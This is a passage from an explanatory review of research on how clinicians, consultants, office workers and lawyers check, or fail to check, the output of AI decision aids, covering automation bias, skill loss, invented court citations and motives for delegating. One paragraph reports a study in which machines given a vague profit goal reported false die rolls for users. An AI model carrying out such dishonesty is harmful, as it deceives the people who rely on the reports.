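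When the doctors could see a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57 percent. When they couldn't see it, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47, or 40 percent, evidently because the same cases misled both the doctors and the AI. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from minus 3 to 37, so wrong advice may have had a substantial effect or none. Without the consultations where the advice was hidden, the researchers might have reported that doctors adopt more than half of an AI's errors.

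The assistant was useful overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in about 75 percent of consultations with it and 62 percent without it. Consultations with the assistant also took 11 percent longer, so the doctors were not simply accepting its suggestions to finish sooner. These results need some caution because one author works for the assistant's maker, the researchers chose difficult cases, and doctors working without the assistant could not look anything up.

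The form of the advice seems to matter too. LMU Klinikum (2026), a university hospital in Munich, reported that radiologists who received step-by-step explanations from an AI were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Radiologists who received a list of possible diagnoses followed incorrect suggestions more often.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

Two small experiments compared novices and experts. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half the estimates were badly wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which labelled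 harmless blood-vessel variations as suspected aneurysms.

The table lists their results alongside those of the mammography and eardrum experiments. The first two rows compare wrong advice with right advice, so, as in the Pakistani trial, the difference combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice gives. The last two rows compare wrong advice with no advice.

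| Experiment | Share of responses | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct grade, right advice → wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct plan for the patient, right advice → wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| Hedman and colleagues | Correct diagnosis, no advice → wrong advice | 35% → 17% | 56% → 36% |
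| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | Scan rated unremarkable, no mark → false mark | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Wrong advice hardly affected senior residents and very experienced aneurysm readers, but it affected experienced mammogram readers and family doctors a good deal. Small groups could account for some of this inconsistency, since the study of residents included only ten senior ones and each group of aneurysm readers gave only 30 ratings of scans with a false mark. The size of the error may also matter. The wrong cancer estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right ones, and the senior residents clearly noticed. They typically rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5, while junior residents gave them a 3.

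Hedman and colleagues conclude that the aid misled less experienced clinicians more often. This is true relative to their initial accuracy, which fell on the three photographs by about half among students and by about a third among the most experienced doctors. In percentage points, however, the experienced doctors lost slightly more, 20 compared with 18 for students. They ended up more accurate than the students mainly because they were more accurate to begin with.

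Knowledge of the particular task may matter more than years of work. In the earlier wound paper, Kücking and colleagues found that people with certified wound care training agreed with 29 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46 percent for people without it. Age made no difference. In the later analysis, people with longer work experience made better decisions, but that result combines right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show that they were better at rejecting errors.

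The clinicians whom an aid misleads most easily may also gain the most from it. In the Madrid trial, the assistant raised the accuracy of the weakest quarter of doctors by about 35 points and made no clear difference to the strongest. The size of that gain is doubtful because the researchers ranked the doctors by their unaided results in the same experiment. A doctor who happened to get hard cases without the AI would look both weak and greatly improved by it. If the pattern is real, keeping such tools away from junior staff would prevent some errors but would also lose the largest benefits.

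### Do clinicians lose the skills they need for checking?

All these experiments measured how clinicians respond to an aid over a few hours at most. Months of daily use could also make clinicians worse at finding problems themselves, if they rarely have to do it. They would then do worse whenever the aid was switched off, and might be less able to spot its errors.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. The centres then used the system or left it off depending on the examination date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three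 months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from about 2 to 10 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

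The study's weak point is that it compares two periods and no centre went without AI throughout, so nobody knows whether adenoma detection would have fallen anyway. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but patients in the two periods may have differed in other ways. The later period fell in the winter of 2021–22, when a wave of Covid could have changed who came for an examination. The centres also carried out far more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so doctors may have been more rushed or more tired.

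Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to a screen that marks growths and looked less carefully when it didn't. Some of Parasuraman's volunteers also kept monitoring worse than the others after the automation was turned off, and they were very unlikely to have forgotten how to read four gauges after less than two hours. Lapsed attention might recover after a few days without the aid, while lost skill would need retraining, but we can't distinguish the two from the Polish data.

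Later work has not resolved the question. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026, and the evidence in the review that AI use weakens unaided performance still rests on this one before-and-after study. The review classes such evidence as a "signal", meaning a result that suggests a hypothesis without confirming it. (A single author chose the studies without aiming to be exhaustive, so others may exist.)

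There is strong evidence that doctors find more adenomas while the AI is switched on. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI marks raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in one and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent in the other. Neither trial tested what happens after months of use, but these gains of 9 to 14 points are larger than the six-point fall in Poland. A clinic that always uses the AI could therefore still detect adenomas in more patients than it did before, even if its doctors got worse at finding them without it.

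It would still depend more heavily on the aid being right. The wound experiment gives a rough idea of how much weaker skills might affect checking. Kücking and colleagues found that participants whose unaided accuracy was 10 percentage points lower agreed with about 2.5 percentage points more of the wrong recommendations, other things being equal. This compares different people on one task, and a doctor whose skills had declined might behave differently. If the result did carry over, a modest loss of skill would make clinicians only slightly more likely to accept an aid's mistakes.

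## How well do office workers check what AI tools give them?

A chatbot's draft of a memo or legal brief is usually harder to check than a diagnosis from a single photograph, because the draft contains many claims and often nobody finds out later which were wrong. Apart from one large experiment with a known right answer, most of the evidence on office work comes from workers' own reports and from court decisions about people who didn't check.

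### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Each consultant did a practice task unaided, then a main task either alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

For 385 of them, the main task was to plan a new shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that GPT-4 could produce useful work of this kind from simple prompts. The other 373 had a case like those BCG uses in job interviews, and had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, and interviews with company insiders that contained details needed to read the figures correctly.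 The researchers had designed the case so that someone who simply pasted everything into GPT-4 would get the wrong answer.

| Task | Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch | Quality of answers (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe launch | Share of steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe launch | Minutes to reach the last step | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case | Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
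| Brand case | Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case | Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The abstract of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes consultants with AI as 19 percent less likely to solve the brand case, but the 19 is a difference in percentage points. Across the two AI groups, 65.2 percent were right, compared with 84.5 percent of those without AI. In relative terms they were about 23 percent less likely to be right, and their error rate more than doubled, from 15.5 to 34.8 percent. (The 12.2 percent gain in completed steps, which appears in the same abstract, is a relative figure. In percentage points it is about 10.)

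The researchers attribute the loss to over-reliance, which is plausible, but they don't report whether the consultants who got the case wrong had read the interviews. The AI groups finished 7 to 11 minutes sooner, and GPT-4 must have saved them some of that time by doing the writing. About two-thirds of the consultants in these groups still gave the right answer, so most either caught the model's mistake or worked the case out themselves.

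Consultants who had received the prompting lessons did worse on the case than those who hadn't, and spent less time on it. The gap in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). If it is real, the lessons may have encouraged consultants to hand over more of the task to GPT-4, including the part it could not do.

Graders who did not know the right answer scored each consultant's recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, and AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Without AI, wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 and right ones 6.0. After adjustment for other factors, AI added between 1.4 and 1.8 points to the wrong ones, which would bring them to about 7. A manager who judged by the quality of the argument would therefore tend to prefer a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it. The estimate is rough because only 20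 people in the unaided group got the case wrong.

The consultants did worse with the aid than without it, even though they had relevant expertise and something to gain from a right answer. The objection that volunteers have no reason to check therefore applies less to these results. The tasks were close to the consultants' own jobs, and BCG had attached consequences to them. It did not reward speed, but the bottom 5 percent lost a form of recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, and supervisors heard about the top 20 percent.

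We can't tell from this study how often this happens in ordinary consulting. The researchers included only one task of this kind and chose it because GPT-4 failed at it, much as the mammography researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. We also can't subtract the loss on the brand case from the gain on the shoe launch, because the loss is in the share of correct answers and the gain is in a quality score. To weigh the loss against the gain, a firm would need to know how many of its tasks resemble each one and how much a wrong recommendation costs it.

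The model was GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, several generations ago. A current model might well solve the brand case from the pasted documents, in which case the same experiment would show a gain. The 19-point drop therefore can't be used to estimate how AI affects consultants' work today. The more durable finding is that people familiar with this kind of work could not reliably tell that the tool was unsuited to it, and that its mistakes read well. Even that may have changed, because chatbots were new to most offices in 2023 and people may have learned where they fail after three years of use. But if the tools are usually right, people may also have learned not to check them, as Dell'Acqua's earlier experiment with recruiters suggests.

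### What workers say about their own checking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers asked each person for three examples of tasks they had done with it. For each example, people answered yes or no to whether they had thought critically. They also rated, on a five-point scale, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it unaided, and in their ability to evaluate the result.

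People reported critical thinking in 555 of 936 examples, or 59 percent. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves.

At least three explanations fit the survey. Trust in AI may make people stop thinking. A lack of checking could also produce the confidence, because people who rarely check rarely discover errors. Or the AI may do some tasks well, in which case workers would be right to trust it and check less. The researchers allowed for the type of task and for people's general trust in AI, but they had no measure of how accurate the AI had been. Moray's objection therefore applies, and the 41 percent of examples without critical thinking could reflect either complacency or good sense.

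"Critical thinking" is also a broader category than verification. Workers counted setting a clear goal and rewording a prompt, as well as judging the answer. In their written comments, 114 of the 319 described comparing the AI's output with outside sources, and 23 described looking up the references it gave. Another group of 77 judged it by more subjective standards, and a currency trader among them had asked whether the ideas "flowed logically". The BCG experiment shows how little this can reveal, since wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored well on exactly that sort of standard. (These numbers are not rates of checking either, because someone may check references routinely and not think to mention it.)

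Self-report is a particular problem for this subject because office workers may remember a quick read as a check, much as Mosier's pilots remembered evidence they had never seen. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking, so they asked about actions that would show it. But they first gave examples of good practice, such as verifying that code is accurate. These examples helped people understand the question, but may also have prompted some to answer yes.

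The 59 percent that got critical thought is a share of the examples people picked, not of all AI use at work. For variety, the researchers asked them for one example of using AI to create something, one of seeking information and one of seeking advice. The participants came from an online panel, and more than 70 percent were under 35.

In a seemingly more alarming survey by Middlesex University researchers, six in ten of 1,923 volunteers in the United States and Canada said that AI "did most of the thinking", according to The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026). That could describe someone who checks every line of a chatbot's first draft or someone who sends the draft straight to a client.

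Surveys by companies that sell AI tools, or tools for checking them, are even weaker evidence, because they share these problems and the companies have a commercial interest in the results. Few employees will tell a pollster that they pass on work unread, so it is not very reassuring when a high share say they check.

### Copying a draft or working with it

An experiment in *Scientific Reports* by Yidan Yin and colleagues tested how copying AI text without contributing to it affects people. Tkacik (2026) explains in *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* that about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did a writing task that resembled their daily work. One group wrote unaided, another worked on their ideas with an AI tool, and the third group copied and pasted AI-written answers. Everyone then did another writing task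 without AI.

Those who copied felt nearly 20 percent less ownership of the result than those who wrote unaided. They were also nearly 10 percent less confident that they could do such work without AI, and found the work nearly 10 percent less meaningful. Those who collaborated with the tool scored about the same as those who didn't use it. The drops in confidence and meaning persisted after the unaided task. But the whole experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show whether they would last until the next day.

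At first, copying also raised enjoyment and satisfaction with the result by up to 29 percent. When the same people then had to write for themselves, their satisfaction fell to 21 percent below that of people who had written unaided both times.

The reported results don't include whether anyone noticed a mistake in the AI's text. They also don't show how many people would copy by choice, because the researchers told the copiers to copy. Copying could still affect checking, because someone who feels that a text isn't theirs may take less care over it. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people with less confidence in themselves reported less critical thinking, so if copying lowers that confidence, it might make later checks less likely. However, the survey found only a correlation, and nobody has tested the whole sequence from copying to lower confidence to less checking.

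### Invented cases in court filings

Court records offer firmer evidence that professionals sometimes sign work they have not checked. A language model asked for precedents can produce a convincing citation to a case that does not exist. Lawyers can discover this by looking up the case, which they have a professional duty to do.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. One early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,398 in early May 2026. Vaquill (2026), citing the database page, gave a total of 2,184 by 10 October, including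 1,492 from the United States.

Many of these cases involve non-professionals, whose mistakes are weak evidence of how well office workers check AI output. The 50 entries dated from 22 April to 6 May 2026 include 28 people who represented themselves and 18 lawyers. A company called LawDistrict found a similar share, 60 percent, among the US cases (reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026)). Someone who can't afford a lawyer may not know that a chatbot invents cases, or how to look up a case.

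In the same 50 entries, Charlotin lists monetary penalties of 1,000 to 17,200 dollars for nine of the 18 lawyers, and none for the people who represented themselves. The other lawyers mostly received warnings, admonishments or orders to explain themselves, and some courts struck out all or part of a brief.

Some of the invented citations also got past the people deciding the case. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial court's order in a case where the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. A second reader offers little protection if they also assume somebody has looked up the citations.

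Lawyers still need to check the output of specialised software. Three of the 18 lawyers had used products made for legal work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, even though such tools retrieve real documents before they answer. Newer versions may do better. These rates describe errors in the software's answers, and how many of those errors reach a judge depends on the lawyer's checking.

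### What the lawyers said

The fullest account of a lawyer failing to check his citations comes from *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York. According to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He told the court that he had found his cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked them himself.

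By his own account he had made some effort, but none of it was verification, which requires evidence independent of the AI tool. Another pass by an AI tool might catch some inventions, but it might equally approve them. Opening the 60 cases in a legal database, at three minutes each, would have taken three hours and caught all 14 inventions.

When the court ordered him to explain the false citations, his reply contained another one, and so did the next brief he tried to file. This is hard to explain as a lapse of attention. The judge found that he had acted in bad faith, because he either knew that his cases were unsupported or had deliberately avoided finding out. She entered judgment against his client in February 2026, and in October ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

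Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes another New York lawyer, who let other people use his login to submit papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One of the papers still contained a chatbot's introduction to its own work, "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". Anyone who had read the page would probably have noticed it. In a different case, a lawyer said that viruses and malware on his computer were to blame, and the court made him pay 1,500 dollars.

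People who know that AI tools make mistakes can still fail to check what the tools produce. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate description of the cases, apparently without checking the decisions themselves. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

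Lawyers give these explanations when they are facing punishment, so they have good reason to choose the one that makes them sound least culpable. The admission in *Flycatcher* is more credible than the malware story, because the lawyer made it under oath and it didn't help him. For the most part, the lawyers in these cases seem not to have looked, whereas some students in the Berlin experiments opened the right readings and still missed the error. The difference may partly reflect the kind of mistake, since a lawyer who searches for an invented case and finds nothing has little to misread.

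### A refunded consultancy report

Invented references have also turned up in work for governments. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to return the final instalment of its fee for a report on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. A university researcher noticed that the published report cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that the consultants had used a tool based on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The government department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

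If the recommendations could stand without the references, reviewers may have concentrated on the argument and treated the footnotes as unimportant. This is a guess, since neither the firm nor the department has published an account of who reviewed what. But it would fit the BCG result, in which graders could not tell a well-argued wrong answer from a right one.

### Why the counts give no error rate

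The number of court decisions about invented citations tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, but lawyers may not have become less careful. The count depends on how many filings people write with AI, how often those filings contain an invention, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year, 2 percent contain an invented case, and courts write about one in ten of those. That gives 200 decisions. If lawyers filed 400,000 such briefs, only 0.5 percent contained an invented case, and courts still wrote about one in ten, there would also be 200 decisions, even though the share of briefs with an invented case would be a quarter as large.

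Nobody has good figures for these quantities. Detection has probably also improved, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and can use automated citation checkers, including one Charlotin built. The database covers only errors that led to a decision, so it leaves out those that nobody caught and those that a lawyer quietly withdrew after an opponent pointed them out.

The errors that courts catch are also unlikely to be typical. In LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, 53 percent were invented citations, 26 percent misrepresented a real case, and 20 percent were false quotations. A search can expose an invented case in a minute or two, but finding a misrepresentation requires reading and understanding the decision. Misrepresentations may therefore be much more common among the errors that courts miss than among those in the database. Estimating how often lawyers miss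 either kind would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings, including those no one had complained about.

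## Do people prefer to hand judgement to a tool?

A lawyer who files a chatbot's citations unchecked may want to save effort, expect the chatbot to do better than he would, or hope to share the blame for any mistakes. The brief looks the same in each case, so we can't tell these motives apart from court records. Experiments can come closer by varying one motive at a time. The motive matters because someone saving effort may skip the check despite knowing that the tool makes mistakes, while someone who expects a better answer may see no need to check.

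### Saving effort

The cleanest test of effort avoidance involves no decision aid. *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) introduced the demand-selection task, in which people repeatedly choose between two decks of cards. Each choice reveals a coloured digit, and the colour determines whether people must judge if the digit is above or below 5, or if it is odd or even. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* describes a version in which the colour stays the same 90 percent of the time in one deck but only 10 percent in the other, so the second deck makes people switch questions much more often. The experimenters don't tell people about this difference, only that they may move between decks and may favour one if it begins to seem preferable.

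Across six experiments, people tended to favour the easier deck, and a wish to avoid mistakes or finish sooner did not fully explain this. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports the same tendency in 811 people, who chose the easier option 65 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had no preference. People with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more, so the tendency isn't limited to people who find the task difficult.

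People prefer the easier task more strongly when the options differ more in difficulty. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, 46 of 50 people favoured the easier of two clearly different tasks. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, where the two levels of difficulty were close, people were mostly indifferent, and some preferred the harder one. An experiment in *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making* offered three kinds of task at two levels of difficulty. Only about 20 percent of people chose by difficulty, and at least as many chose the kind of task they liked. Effort seems to be one consideration among several, and an average of 65 percent includes people who hardly care about it.

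Skipping a check may cause problems later, a risk that people don't face when they pick the easier deck. Research on cognitive offloading, which means using an external aid or a physical action to reduce mental work, comes closer to that trade-off. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people had to remember to drag certain numbered circles to an unusual edge of the screen. They could rely on memory, or move those circles towards that edge at the start as a reminder.

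The experimenters gave people fewer points for circles they remembered with reminders than for circles they remembered unaided. Suppose someone remembers 55 percent of the circles unaided and all of them with reminders. If a circle is worth 10 points from memory and 5 with reminders, memory is the better choice, because it earns 5.5 points per circle on average. If a circle is worth 6 with reminders, reminders are the better choice. The experimenters measured each person's accuracy both ways, so they could work out who was using reminders too often. On average, people used them more than their own results justified.

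People used reminders too often partly because they underrated their memories. But a group that became overconfident after easy practice and encouraging feedback still used them slightly too often. Chhavi Sachdeva and Sam Gilbert then paid people for their performance, and the excess shrank but did not disappear. They inferred that people had also been avoiding effort, since payment should not change which option a person believes will score higher. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because payment could also prompt people to judge their memories more carefully.

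There is also some sense in setting the extra reminders. People forgot about 45 percent of the circles without reminders and only about 5 percent with them. Always setting a reminder would lose someone a few points in the game, but the same habit would work well for taking medication.

### When rejecting the advice takes more work

A reminder rarely gives wrong advice, so these experiments can't show whether people accept errors to save effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked each figure right or wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They required a randomly chosen half of the workers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, which made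 rejecting a figure more work than accepting it.

The researchers scored the last seven tables, on which four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Workers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions and let more of the wrong ones through, as the effort account predicts. However, they also made fewer false overrides, in which a person replaces an aid's correct answer with a wrong one. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, with no clear difference after statistical adjustment.

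An aid that is wrong four times in seven is also far worse than most aids people use. If workers treated a better aid the same way, the extra work might raise accuracy, because there would be more correct suggestions to leave alone. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless correction.

Lack of effort may not fully explain the missed errors either. Someone who suspects that a suggestion is wrong but can't work out the correct figure may give up and accept it, which reflects limited ability as well as laziness. Workers caught 82 percent of misspelt or invented figures and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules. More diligent checking might not have helped them much with that last group.

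A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect their accuracy. Suspicion also helped in this task because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. Sceptics rejected more of the right suggestions as well, so they could easily have been the less accurate group with an aid that was right 19 times out of 20.

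Half of the workers could win a 75 pence bonus if they finished in the most accurate tenth, but the chance of a bonus made no clear difference. In the reminder experiments, by contrast, payment reduced over-use. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter. Beck and colleagues also suggest that the workers were already trying hard, in which case the difficulty of the tables limited them more than their motivation did.

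### Expecting a better answer

Researchers can isolate trust in the source by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments that did this. In one, people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received a numerical estimate as advice, and could then revise their answer. The weight of advice was about 0.45 when they believed the estimate came from an algorithm and about 0.30 when they believed it came from other people. Using the advice took the same effort in both cases, so effort can't explain the gap. The same preference appeared when people forecast which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive.

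*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) had reported an apparently opposite result four years earlier. Volunteers forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, then chose whether to be paid according to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

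Differences in what people knew and what they were choosing between explain much of the conflict. Logg's volunteers had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found was strongest in people who had. Logg's main comparison was also between an algorithm and other people. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when volunteers had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be ordinary confidence in oneself.

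The kind of task also matters. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that describing a task as more objective makes them more willing to use one. This helps explain why people might accept a computed route to the airport but not a computed choice of partner. The pattern does not always hold, since Logg's volunteers followed algorithmic advice about romantic attraction.

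Expertise also changes how people respond to advice. The professional forecasters in Logg's last experiment relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result of this under-reliance. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than the others, but the same independence can reduce accuracy when the advice is good.

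But people can prefer an algorithm without thinking it is more accurate. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a legal study of consumers' choices between human and algorithmic decision-makers, found that people often preferred the algorithm, and that their choices depended more on its relative costs and benefits to them than on its relative accuracy. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst's team, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that some of the earlier refusals were more about giving up control than about expecting bad forecasts.

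### What chatbots add

Recent experiments suggest that aversion to chatbots is less widespread than Dietvorst's result might lead us to expect, given that most users have seen one make a mistake. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes work by Steven Shaw and a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania, who distinguish cognitive offloading from "cognitive surrender". Using a calculator as part of your own reasoning is offloading, while surrender means adopting the machine's judgement as your own without scrutiny.

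Their first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online. They answered reasoning problems designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer, and those with a chatbot could choose whether to consult it. The researchers secretly controlled whether the chatbot answered correctly. People with a chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate than those without one when it was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. On these figures, a chatbot would improve the average score if it was right more than three times in eight, assuming people kept treating it the same way.

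Whether "surrender" is a fair word depends on whether the volunteers had good reason to trust the chatbot. Someone who has found a chatbot reliable on similar puzzles might sensibly take its answer, and would then be wrong whenever the experimenters made the chatbot wrong. The experiment also doesn't separate two motives for consulting the chatbot, saving thought and getting a better answer. People with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its errors, which matches the findings of the annotation experiment and the office survey by Lee and colleagues, but researchers didn't assign trust at random in any of the three studies.

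People may respond differently to statistical models and chatbots because they get different feedback about errors. Dietvorst's volunteers saw the forecasts next to the true outcomes, so the errors were obvious. In the annotation experiment, half of the workers received three wrong suggestions at the start but had to spot the errors themselves, and this early exposure made no clear difference to how they treated later suggestions. A chatbot's user is usually in the same position as those workers, since a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one. If this explanation is correct, aversion protects people mainly from aids whose errors are easy to see.

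### Sharing the blame

The third motive, having someone or something else to blame, is harder to isolate because a person may also have good reasons to delegate. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared delegation to a machine with delegation to another person in a laboratory experiment where the decision could harm someone else. Decision-makers escaped punishment more easily when they had delegated to a machine. This gives people a reason to prefer a machine even if it is no more accurate and saves no more work than a human assistant.

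People who escape punishment by using a machine don't necessarily feel less responsible. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had pairs of decision-makers divide money between themselves and others. Some people shared the decision with another human and others with a computer, but this made no significant difference to how responsible or guilty they felt or how selfishly they chose. In an earlier experiment, *Rage Against the Machine* (2018), Gogoll and Uhl found that people were reluctant to give a machine a task that affected someone else, and that observers took a rather critical view of those who did. So people may resent someone's decision to use a machine but still punish that person less if harm follows.

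A stronger effect appeared when people could profit from a machine's dishonesty. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid volunteers according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent were honest when they could instead give a machine a general goal, such as maximising profit. The vague instruction let them benefit from a lie without telling it themselves. However, a doctor or lawyer who leaves a judgement to software usually wants the right answer, unlike these volunteers, who wanted a false one.

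Professionals also have to consider how a court would judge them. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors in hypothetical cases where a patient had been harmed. When the AI advised standard care, doctors were safer accepting the advice than rejecting it. When it advised unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection. If real jurors think the same way, doctors have a reason to follow an AI tool whether or not they believe it.

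That protection has limits, since judges still fined the lawyers who blamed ChatGPT for invented cases. None of these four lines of research measured verification, so they leave open whether people check less when they expect to escape blame. They do show that blame can affect the choice to delegate, or at least its consequences, when the machine neither saves effort nor improves accuracy.

### "AI did most of the thinking"

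In a 2026 Middlesex University study, 58 percent of participants said that AI "did most of the thinking", which might suggest that people like to delegate. The study's author, doctoral student Sarah Baldeo, had 1,923 volunteers complete ten simulated work tasks with AI tools of their choice, such as ranking competing projects and planning with incomplete information. Many said they preferred AI for its speed, even if it meant thinking less deeply, according to Asianet Newsable.

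But using AI was part of the exercise, so the 58 percent figure doesn't show how many would have chosen to hand the tasks over. Baldeo had also looked for people who already used AI at work. According to AfroTech, she recruited them through professional networks, online forums, LinkedIn and direct invitations. They are unlikely to represent workers in general.

The study is correlational. People who modified or rejected more of the AI's suggestions reported more confidence in their own reasoning, and those who relied on it more heavily reported less. Passive use may lower confidence, but people who doubt their own reasoning may also accept more of what the AI offers, as the underconfident volunteers did with reminders. The experiment by Yidan Yin and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation, because people randomly assigned to copy AI text lost confidence. In a press release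 from ID Quotient Advisory Group (2026), the company Baldeo runs, she says active users were more confident "because of tool usage". Her data can't establish that, or whether the confident users' answers were any better.

### A preference or a habit?

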